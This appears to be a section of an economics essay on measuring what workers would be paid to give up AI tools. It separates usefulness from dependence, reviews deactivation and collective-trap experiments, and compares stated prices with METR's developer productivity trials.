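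A third question, based on Kahneman and colleagues' choosers, avoids some of these difficulties. Before an employer sets up next month's benefits, a worker could be asked whether she would rather have AI tools for the month or $200 on top of her pay. The outcomes are the same as in the usual question, but she isn't asked to sell anything or spend her own money, so she has less to protest about. Comparing her group's answers with those of people who faced the usual question would almost isolate the endowment effect. This might still underestimate the effect, because someone who has used AI every day for two years may feel that she is giving it up however the question is worded.

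The questions should make clear to subscribers whether the sum they would pay comes on top of their subscription. To count protests separately, researchers should ask people who refuse to pay anything why they refuse. The questions also need larger samples. If the Stanford group split its present sample of about 1,900 in two, and the answers to both questions varied as much as the existing ones, it could detect a twofold gap within a single wave. But the gap would have to roughly double from one wave to the next before the group could distinguish the change from chance.

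The endowment effect may distort the employer's price less. Students showed no endowment effect for tokens that they could only exchange for cash, and a company that values AI by the profit it adds should treat it in much the same way. Kahneman and colleagues did expect firms to hold on to plants and product lines that they would never buy, and a manager who fought for an AI contract might be just as reluctant to give it up. Still, a finance department can check the manager's figure against the company's accounts, while nobody can check the figure of an engineer who says she would want $2,000 to give up AI.

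## Separating usefulness from dependence

The engineer's price of $2,000 for a month without AI would reflect both the tools' usefulness and her dependence on them, as the aircraft mechanic's $800 did. This would be true even if she were honest and feeling that the tools were hers hadn't raised her price.

### Why the price cannot be split by asking harder

Take a freelance translator who charges by the page. Before she used AI, she earned $100 a day. With AI she earns $120. If she lost it tomorrow, she would earn only $90, because she has let her glossaries go out of date and has become slow at writing a first draft from an empty screen. Leaving aside the effort AI saves her and anything she does with it in the evenings, she should want $30 a day to go without it:

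*Price = (earnings with AI − earnings before AI) + (earnings before AI − earnings after losing AI)*

*$30 = ($120 − $100) + ($100 − $90)*

The $20 is usefulness. The $10 is dependence, the distance she would fall below her old level.

The $100 appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so it cancels out. A translator who earned $90 before AI and has lost none of her skill would also honestly ask for $30. So would one who has earned $120 all along, and so gained nothing from the tools, but would now earn only $90 without them.

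A productivity trial has the same problem if it forbids AI to people who use it every day. If researchers took the tools away from our translator on half her days, they would compare $120 with $90 and conclude that AI raises her output by a third. The same tools would raise output by a fifth among translators who had never used them. So even if her price for giving up AI matched the trial's result, a third of that price could reflect dependence.

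The difference matters most to a forecaster when the price changes. Suppose the translator wants $45 two years from now. If she earns $135 with AI, the tools are doing more of the job than they used to. If she still earns $120 with AI but would make only $75 without it, the tools haven't improved and she has become worse at translating on her own. A growing gap caused by dependence is still some evidence of delegation, because people mostly get rusty at work they have handed over. But they get rusty only after handing it over, so this evidence comes late for a leading indicator.

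Strictly, the $100 should be what she would earn today if she had never used AI, which may differ from what she earned back then. Translators who work by hand keep improving, and if she would have reached $105 by now, the $30 splits into $15 and $15.

Dependence also fades as she relearns. She might earn $80 a day in her first week without the tools, then $87, $93 and $100 in the next three weeks, an average of $90 over the month. Spread over a full year, the same lost earnings would come to less than $1 a day. The price of giving up the tools for one month therefore reflects far more dependence than one-twelfth of the price of giving them up for a year.

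Dependence can also be negative. If the tools had taught her skills she kept, she might earn $110 without them. She would then ask for only $10 to give them up, half of what AI adds to her earnings.

### Whether people get worse when AI goes away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. About half had a chatbot for the first twelve. It already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Nobody's pay depended on getting them right, and anyone could skip a problem.

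Those who had lost the chatbot solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent.

That gap is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and someone who is bad at fractions can easily solve three with a chatbot. This excluded 6 of the 191 people in the chatbot group and 41 of the 163 in the other, so the chatbot group kept more of its weak members. To address this, they repeated the experiment with a short test beforehand, which everyone took without help. Among the 585 people left after exclusions, the gap was much smaller: the chatbot group solved 71 percent and the other group 77 percent. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7 percent, could have been due to chance.

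The gaps appeared again in the third experiment, which used reading comprehension. People who had lost the chatbot answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent in the comparison group.

How people had used the chatbot seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot, and the few who ignored it solved 89 percent. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

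Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Some of the six-point gap is probably due to practice, because the people without a chatbot had just done eleven problems by hand. But Liu and colleagues suggest another cause. Once people get answers in seconds, they may expect problems to take less time, so doing them by hand feels like more work than before. A worker could then be as skilled as ever but more dependent on AI, wanting more money to give it up because working without it has become more unpleasant.

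The evidence from other short experiments is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not. The comparison was not randomized, so those who asked may already have been struggling. But those who never asked got substantially better as they went along, as a translator who kept working by hand would.

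*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people playing a game with discs scored higher while they had an AI's help, but on average the help made no reliable difference once it was gone. Only the players who thought aloud a lot in their conversations with the AI played better afterwards than people who had never had its help.

Studies lasting weeks or months provide better evidence about dependence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these along with shorter ones. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice than students who never had it, but worse when they later worked on their own. A tutoring version that guided students through the steps mostly avoided this harm. Programmers randomly given access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without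 it.

The review's nearest match to the translator is a study of doctors doing their normal work. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The fall is large, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so some of it may have other causes, such as a change in the patients.

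A tool can also be useful without making workers dependent on it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-service agents who used software that suggested replies based on the best agents' conversations. During software outages, these agents still did better than agents who had never had it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. A survey would have found that they wanted fairly little money to give it up, relative to how much it had helped them.

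These studies suggest that people end up better off after losing a tool that showed them how to do the work, and worse off after losing one that simply did it for them. If that holds up, dependence should be largest for the tools closest to automation, and a forecaster might want to track it in its own right. But the pattern comes from a handful of very different tasks, and nobody has yet measured what workers would need to be paid to give up the tools in any of them.

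### Dependence without any loss of skill

A worker can also come to depend on AI because she has arranged her week around it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, kept a diary while going four working days without language models. They put off or dropped tasks, sent emails without the usual AI polish, and found it tiring to think up search terms. Some worked overtime because they had underestimated how much longer tasks would take.

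Oh and colleagues read this as a sign that people had reorganized their work, and they warn against treating it as a loss of ability. For most of what the diaries describe, that seems right. A student who leaves her literature search until Thursday night because AI does it in ten minutes has not forgotten how to search. She will be in trouble if the tool vanishes on Thursday, and fine two weeks later, once she has started planning differently. (One participant, a junior developer, did call himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", which sounds more like a skill he never acquired.)

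These diaries suggest that the price people put on a short break from AI can mislead in two ways. People who underestimate how long work takes without AI will ask for too little. People who can postpone tasks until the tools come back will find a few days without them fairly painless, so they may need much less per day for a four-day break than for a month-long one. One participant said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

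Several questionnaires are meant to measure dependence directly, and they draw mostly on clinical work on addiction. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave some of them to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 and also asked whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots. The 74 who said yes did not score as dependent on the questionnaires. They described using chatbots constantly, wanting to be efficient and handing tasks over, which a scale designed to detect craving and distress could easily miss. Even with a better scale, no researcher knows how many dollars to subtract for each point from the price a worker sets for giving up AI tools.

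### Paying people to stop

Researchers can better separate usefulness from dependence by having people take a break and seeing whether the payment they ask for changes. The best example so far is a study of Facebook, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019). Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American users in the autumn of 2018 and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The offers were real, made through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, the median was $100 and the mean $180.

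The computer then offered $102 to about a third of the participants and nothing to almost everyone else. The offer was $102 because a pilot had suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. Among the 1,661 participants who had asked for less than $102, chance alone determined which 580 took the break and which 1,081 did not. Allcott and colleagues repeatedly checked the public profile pages and found the first group's accounts deactivated 90 percent of the time.

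The break from Facebook freed up an hour a day, which people spent watching television alone, doing other solitary activities, and seeing friends and family. They also spent less time on other social media, knew less about the news, and held less polarized views on policy. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of what therapy and self-help programmes achieve. Some weeks later, they reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than people who hadn't taken the break, a drop of 23 percent. But among iPhone owners, who could copy the figure from their phone's usage record, the drop was 8 percent and might have been chance.

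Allcott and colleagues also asked participants how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for the four weeks after the break, once on the day the break was announced and again when it ended. Those who had kept Facebook asked for more the second time, apparently because they hadn't considered that Thanksgiving was coming, while those who had been away asked for less. The difference between the two changes was $14 to $18, about 14 percent of what the group that had been away originally wanted.

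That 14 percent could understate or overstate how much of Facebook's price reflects dependence. When people first named their price for the four weeks after the month away, they already knew whether they would be spending that month off Facebook. Anyone who expected to miss it less afterward would have asked for less from the start, so the later fall reflects only the change they didn't expect. Economists call this failure of foresight projection bias, in which people assume their future wants will resemble their present ones.

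However, the people who took the break had just heard the figure $102, and their price for the next four weeks immediately jumped. If the figure's influence wore off during the month, that explains some of the 14 percent drop. The comparison also excluded the 39 percent of users who had asked for $102 or more.

Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *The economic effects of Facebook*. They studied more than 1,700 people, who valued a week of Facebook at $67, and kept a random group of them off it for a week. That group valued Facebook more afterwards. Mosquera and colleagues think these people may have missed information or felt something like an addict's craving. Perhaps people miss Facebook after a week but need longer to get used to being without it. That would reconcile the two results, but no one has tested it. If AI is similar, workers asked after one week without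 it might name their highest price for giving it up.

### Habits people regret and habits they don't

Depending on something is different from using it more than you would like. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure both for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2021). About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded how long they spent on six kinds of phone use, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsing. For three weeks, some of them earned $2.50 for every hour of use they cut. They cut 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they still used their phones 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something more today makes people want it more tomorrow, and using it less makes them want it less.

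Other participants got a tool that let them set their own daily limits. They used the apps 22 minutes a day less and were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, so they evidently expected to use the apps more than they would want to. Using a model based on these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that such self-control problems account for 31 percent of the time people spend on the apps, or 48 minutes a day.

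Overuse is probably only a small part of the price. In *Digital addiction*, a later brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks. By comparison, the Facebook users studied in 2018 wanted an average of $180 to give up one site for four weeks. Overuse costs so little because the extra minutes are the ones people care least about keeping or losing.

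The brief also points out that habit formation need not make anyone worse off, since it can reflect learning or a worthwhile investment. Much dependence on AI at work must be of this kind. An engineer who reorganizes her projects around a coding assistant will suffer if she loses it for a month, but reorganizing may still have been the right choice, and she might not want to use the assistant any less. So if a researcher asked workers whether they wished they used AI less, and subtracted that regret from the price they would accept to give it up, the price would still include nearly all the dependence.

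### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a paid break from AI in the spring and summer of 2026 and reported the results in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the main services. Of those in the fourteen-day group who finished the study, 81 percent complied fully.

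The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had started asking colleagues or relatives things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their mood, general well-being and working time did not detectably change.

The working hours don't show how much AI had helped these people in their jobs. If they had been taking the time AI saved them as leisure, like the workers in the Bank of Korea's survey, they would work the same hours without it, but harder. They could also get less done, or do it worse, as the Korean diarists did. Zhao and colleagues studied people's social lives and did not measure output.

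Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was too small to distinguish from zero. This repeats the Facebook result, in which people reported changing their habits more than their devices recorded. Their stated prices might well fall for the same reason, so it would help to make the second price as real as the first.

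The break reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, but daily time spent on ChatGPT made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become part of people's routines over the years. If so, how long someone has used AI could be a better sign of dependence than how heavily they use it.

The experiment can't show how much of a high price reflects usefulness and how much reflects dependence, because it included only people who had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. According to the curve that Stanford economists fitted to their March 2026 survey, about a quarter of all AI users would have refused that amount, and the share is surely larger among people who use ChatGPT every day. METR's median technical worker would have readily refused it.

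### Asking before, during and after

A better study would combine the random assignment of these experiments with repeated questions about the price, and would offer enough money to bring in the people who need AI most. It might run like this, with translators as the example:

1. Translators who use AI every day name the smallest payment they would accept for each of the next four weeks without it.
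2. The researchers draw one offer and announce it to everybody. A lottery among those whose price it meets decides who takes the break and collects the money.
3. Each week, the researchers ask both groups what they would need to go without AI for the coming week, and hold a few people to their answers.
4. They ask both groups again a month after the tools come back.

Everyone hears the same offer, so it can't cause a difference between the two groups' later answers, as the $102 offer may have done. The group that keeps AI shows whether prices are changing for another reason, such as a holiday or a new model.

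If everyone were like the translator who would earn $80, $87, $93 and $100 a day over four weeks without AI, the answers would look like this:

| When the researchers ask | Price per day, takes the break | Price per day, keeps AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | $40 | $40 |
| After one week | $33 | $40 |
| After two weeks | $27 | $40 |
| After three weeks | $20 | $40 |
| A month after AI returns | $35 | $40 |

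The four weekly prices average $30, which is what she would ask for the whole month. The prices stop falling at $20, so $20 of that average reflects the tool's usefulness and the other $10 reflects her dependence on it. The last row is invented, but real data there would show how quickly the habit comes back.

Real answers would be messier. Translators who put off work during the break will have a backlog by the third week and will want more money to continue. Others will find the break easier than they feared and ask for less, although they are no quicker than before. To tell relearning from relief, the researchers could have both groups translate ordinary text without AI for an hour at the beginning and the end. If the people on the break got faster and the others didn't, at least part of the fall in their price reflects relearned skill. If some skills take longer than a month to come back,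 as may be true of the doctors', part of the $20 will also reflect dependence.

Money is the main obstacle. The Facebook experiment paid 580 people $102 each, or about $59,000, and needed that many to detect a fall of 14 percent. At $3,000 for a month without AI, 580 technical workers would cost $1.74 million, and their employers would have to agree. A week would be cheaper, but it might measure only the worst of the disruption.

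The Stanford group could start by asking its respondents when they began using AI, then comparing prices among people who use it equally often for similar work. If the price rose steadily with years of use, dependence would be a likely reason. But the comparison could mislead, because people who took up AI early may also be the ones it suits best.

None of these designs measures the $100 itself. To do that, researchers would need to find people who have not started using AI, measure their work, give half of them the tools, and take the tools away some months later. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on new users to become harder as fewer people remain who don't use AI, and in occupations such as programming there may already be too few of them.

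## When the price depends on what everyone else does

A translator who goes a month without AI has to compete with translators who still use it. She will want to be paid for the extra work and also for delivering later than her competitors, which her clients will notice. If every translator lost AI for the same month, her clients would have nobody faster to turn to, so she might ask for much less, or even pay for it to happen. Researchers who ask only about her own access will miss this difference.

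### Leaving TikTok alone and leaving it together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference for social media. In 2023 they asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations:

1. The student leaves the platform and everyone else stays.
2. The researchers have also offered the other participating students at her university money to leave.
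3. One student, drawn at random, decides for all the participating students, including herself. If she chooses to have everyone leave, the researchers pay the others what they require.

In the third situation, a student's price could be negative because she could turn down money to have everyone leave. The students accepted or rejected a series of offers under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules.

| Average for four weeks | 371 TikTok users | 235 Instagram users |
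|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Leaving when the others have been asked to leave | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The typical student felt less strongly than these averages suggest. The median TikTok user would pay about $10 for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user still wanted to be paid about $10. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave.

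Someone who wants $55 to leave TikTok and would pay $24 to be rid of it seems to be contradicting herself. But she is comparing TikTok with two different things. If she leaves alone, she is the one person who hasn't seen what everybody is talking about. If everyone leaves, there is nothing to miss. The average price of leaving alone therefore has two parts:

*Price of leaving alone = what TikTok's existence is worth to her + cost of being left out*

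*$55 = −$24 + $79*

The $79 is the gap between the two answers. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it did not exist. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports why students kept using platforms they wished would go away. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 percent of the TikTok users and 76 percent of the Instagram users.

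Students who did not use TikTok would pay even more, $65 on average, to have the others leave it. A survey of only TikTok users would miss these non-users.

To check that students weren't just objecting to technology, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users wanted less money to give up the apps if everyone else would lose them too, but they still wanted a substantial amount.

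The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers promised to run a campus-wide break only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. They admit that this came close to deceiving people, although students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of the break happening at 45 percent on average. The sample was also self-selected, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. So the average student probably dislikes these platforms less than the table suggests.

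Traps may also exist where people compete for rank. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American consumers about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of those who had bought some for themselves, 44 percent would prefer a world without them. (The draft also gave higher figures for TikTok, $59 and $28, which the economists later revised.)

### Two workers and one promotion

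Ana and Ben are analysts competing for a promotion that each values at $4,000. If they have the same tools, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only one has AI in the month before the decision, that person has a 75% chance. AI also saves Ana tedious work that she would pay $300 a month to avoid.

If both keep AI, Ana can expect half of the $4,000 plus the $300, or $2,300. If she alone gives it up, she can expect a quarter of the $4,000, or $1,000, so she should ask for $1,300. But if both give it up, she has an even chance again, worth $2,000, and needs only $300. The other $1,000 in her price makes up for her lower chance of getting the $4,000 when Ben still has AI and she doesn't.

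She would still want $1,300 if Ben had already lost his tools, because she would then be giving up an advantage over him. The students who wanted $39 to leave TikTok, even after others had been asked to leave, may have had a similar reason. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy being among the few with access.

Now suppose that AI makes Ana's month worse, because she spends it checking a machine's drafts instead of writing her own.

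| What AI does to Ana's month, apart from the promotion | Ana gives it up alone | Ana and Ben both give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Saves her $300 of effort | wants $1,300 | wants $300 |
| Makes no difference | wants $1,000 | wants nothing |
| Makes it $200 worse | wants $800 | would pay $200 |

In the last row, Ana is in a trap because she asks for $800 to give up a tool she wishes nobody had. Some workers may already be in her position. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel they have to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

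Colleagues can affect the price through deadlines as well as promotions. A manager who sees most of her team finishing reports in two days will start to set two-day deadlines. Someone without AI who could have met the old deadlines by working a little harder will miss the new ones, and may eventually lose his job. In the earlier illustration, $450 of the engineer's $2,000 price was for career risk. If new deadlines raised that part to $1,450, her price would rise by half, to $3,000, even though the tools had not improved and no machine had taken over any of her work.

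Competition can also lower the payment workers would need to give up AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economist hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images with AI recommendations, and varied whether an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. When the evaluator could see, some relied on it less because they feared looking unsure of their own judgment, and did worse work as a result. Workers like these might accept a small payment to give up a tool when others can see them using it.

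Colleagues who keep AI can also help a worker who gives it up. If Ana can ask a friend on another team to summarize a long document for her, a month without AI is easier than it would be if the whole office lost it. In a cooperative office, then, each worker's price could be higher when everyone gives up AI than when only one person does. Which effect is larger probably varies a lot between workplaces.

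The employer's price leaves out the contest between Ana and Ben, since the company promotes one of them either way. But companies also compete with each other, so a law firm that withdrew AI while other firms kept it could lose clients, and would want to be paid for that loss.

### Asking about everyone's AI

Nobody appears to have asked workers how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, for themselves and all their colleagues to give up AI. The closest study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), is about teenagers' homework. The researchers asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, which normally costs $60. Each parent answered four times, assuming in turn that 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. The offers were real, and the researchers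 settled them using the scenario closest to the actual percentage.

Parents would pay about $11 more when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did, a rise of over 60 percent. Some of them might have taken wide use as a sign that the tools were good. To test this, the researchers told some parents in another group that 40 percent of teenagers used AI and told the rest that 80 percent did. The two sets of parents did not differ significantly in how good they thought the product was.

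The researchers also told a random half of parents in the main experiment about a study in which students who had learned with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they would still pay just as much for the subscription. They were also more likely to prefer that no student could use AI, at 57 percent against 44 percent of the other parents. Like Ana, many parents seem to have been buying something for their own child that they would rather no child had.

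The question about a ban was a hypothetical yes or no, so the study gives no price for a world without AI homework. The respondents were also parents, not workers, and their children were getting something new rather than losing something they had. Still, a similar effect among workers would be a serious problem for forecasters, because the price of giving up AI would rise as it spread through an occupation, even if the tools stayed the same.

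Other people's adoption probably explains little of the rise in the Stanford figures. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the share of American adults using AI grew by roughly 8 percentage points. At the parents' rate of $1.83 for every 10 points, that would add about $1.50 to the price of giving up AI for three months, or 50 cents a month. The median user's monthly price rose by $8.

With an employer's help, researchers could ask workers the collective question in a way that has real consequences. They would ask everyone on a team how much they would need to be paid for the whole team to lose AI for a month, then pick one member at random whose answer would decide, as in the third situation with TikTok. This would remove the rivalry within the team, but not with other teams or companies.

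### Paying to escape automation

In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) studied a separate question, how much people would pay to make an occupation safer from automation. They surveyed 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60 in autumn 2023.

Each person imagined having a 40-year-old son or daughter and chose seven times between two careers for that child. The careers differed in education, rank, yearly pay (between 75,000 and 130,000 francs) and automation risk, defined as a 30, 45 or 60 percent chance that technology could completely replace the occupation within ten years. The study used age 40 because someone that age is near the top of a career, too old to retrain cheaply and too young to retire.

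Respondents would give up salary worth almost 20 percent of the median wage for a risk 10 points lower. Men, younger people, more educated people and those more comfortable with risk would give up somewhat less.

That is a very high price. A 20 percent pay cut for ten years adds up to two years' wages. For someone who only weighs the odds, accepting that cut to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing the occupation makes sense only if the loss would cost about twenty years' wages, which is most of what a 40-year-old has left to earn. Many people whose occupation disappeared would find other work at lower pay, so they would lose only part of their wages.

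Cautious people would reasonably pay more than the odds suggest, and people may be more cautious for a child than for themselves. But the answers were hypothetical, and the later survey of Swiss adolescents by Gschwendt and colleagues gives a much lower figure. The adolescents wanted 853 francs a month to accept 20 more points of risk, which is about 12 percent of a typical salary, or 6 percent for every 10 points. Their risk also covered five years instead of ten, which should have made it more frightening. Cattaneo and colleagues defend their method by citing a study of call-centre workers whose hypothetical job choices closely matched their real ones.

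Even if the true figure is 6 percent, a worker on the median wage might ask for a fifth of a month's pay to give up her AI tools for a month, and also accept a 6 percent pay cut to move to a safer occupation. Going without the tools for a month would not make her current occupation safer.

Cattaneo and colleagues' measure would not work as a leading indicator either. It is a price per 10 points of risk, so it could stay the same while the risk doubled.

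Workers can also make automation more likely for one another. *Labor as Capital*, by Cullen, Li and Li, models a firm that uses AI to capture what its workers know. If each worker owns her own data, she shares her knowledge freely, but this strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the others, and all of them may end up worse off. Owning the data jointly avoids this. An engineer who corrects a coding assistant all day may similarly be helping her employer do without her colleagues. The price she would ask to give up the assistant for a month will not include that harm, because most of it falls on her colleagues.

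### Whether the fear of falling behind should count

Ana would be $1,300 worse off if she gave up AI while Ben kept it. Losing a promotion is a real loss to her, even though Ben gains what she loses. So one could argue that researchers should not remove the competitive part from her price.

The full $1,300 is the right figure for predicting what Ana will do. She will compare it with what she is offered when she decides whether to join a productivity trial, move to an employer that bans AI or buy her own subscription. The developers who turned down METR's trial faced the same kind of decision, and METR would have had to compensate them for any expected loss from falling behind colleagues.

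The argument fails when researchers add up prices. Ana and Ben together would ask for $2,600, but if both lost AI they would be only $600 worse off in total, because one of them would still get the promotion. The Stanford group's national total of $172 billion could include some of this double counting. The amount is probably small for the half of users who would accept $11 or less, since they can't have much to lose at work without AI. It could be larger for the people who refused $500, whose answers strongly affect the total.

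The price also fails as a check on claims about productivity. If the promotion were worth $8,000 instead of $4,000, Ana would ask for $2,300 instead of $1,300 to give up the same tool.

Forecasting is a harder case. Fear of falling behind makes people adopt AI, so a price that includes that fear may be a reasonable guide to how fast AI will spread through an occupation. But widespread use is not the same as automation, and accountants who all use AI because the others do may all still have jobs in ten years. A forecaster would want to know whether the price each worker would accept if everyone gave up AI was rising too. If that price stayed at $300 while the price for giving it up alone rose from $1,300 to $3,000, the rise would more likely come from competition than from automation.

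The length of time matters more when all workers give up AI than when one worker does. If all translators lost AI for a month, their clients would wait, and the threat to their jobs would be the same afterwards. If they all lost it for ten years, many would keep work that a machine would otherwise have taken, and some might pay a great deal for that. The same translators might each want thousands of dollars to give up AI for a month if the others kept it.

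## Comparing the price with productivity trials

A translator who wants thousands of dollars to give up AI for a month presumably expects the month to go badly without it. Productivity trials can test part of that expectation. Most of the useful trials have studied software developers. In the best known, developers believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

### Slower with AI, and keeping it anyway

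In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The tasks came from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to write), and the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

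The jobs were real, such as fixing a reported bug. Each developer forecast how long a job would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers usually worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

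*ln(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × ln(forecast time without AI)*

Here *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The equation includes the forecast because, by chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. They took 34 percent longer on average before adjusting for difficulty, and 19 percent longer after (β is about 0.17), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

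A price based on that belief would be badly wrong. Take a freelancer who charges by the job, works 160 hours a month with AI and values an hour at $50. If she thinks AI cuts her time by 20 percent, she expects the same jobs to take 200 hours by hand, so she should ask for $2,000 to give it up. If AI instead adds 19 percent to her time, the jobs would take about 134 hours by hand, and she would be roughly $1,300 better off without it. Offering her real money would not correct her answer, because she already believes it.

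But 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs fully explain why. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI, and one said he went on Twitter while waiting for it to write code. Someone who takes a fifth longer but finishes the day less tired could reasonably want to be paid to give up the tool.

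Some may also have kept Cursor because they hoped to get better at using it, but there is little evidence that practice helps. The only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and the average speedup for the two is about zero.

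The 19 percent slowdown also comes from an unusual kind of work. These developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done often. One of them, working with an unfamiliar tool, estimated that AI had saved him three hours. Most developers do some unfamiliar work each month, so the price they set for giving up AI for a month would reflect that work too.

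### What a refusal is worth

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, and they completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

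METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to 24 minutes each. The trial will measure a time saving of 31 percent if he submits all ten, but only 10 percent if he holds back the three that AI speeds up most.

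Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

The refusals make the estimate of speed unreliable, but they might help us estimate the price of giving up AI. Suppose half of a developer's hours in the trial would be without AI. He would then be paid $100 for every two hours, one of them without AI. If he declines, he must expect to lose more than $100 by working that hour without AI.

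That is too simple, because METR randomized tasks, not hours, and tasks take longer without AI if AI is any use. Suppose a developer would do a job for his project anyway, and it would take one hour with AI or *k* hours by hand. If he enters it in the trial, he works (*k* + 1)/2 hours on average, all of them paid. Of those, (*k* − 1)/2 are extra hours that he could have avoided by keeping the job out of the trial. He should therefore decline only if an hour of his time is worth more than:

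*$50 × (k + 1)/(k − 1)*

| How many times faster he thinks AI makes him | Share of trial hours without AI | Declining implies that an AI-free hour costs him more than | and that an hour of his time is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | $90 | $450 |
| 2 | 67% | $75 | $150 |
| 3 | 75% | $67 | $100 |
| 10 | 91% | $55 | $61 |

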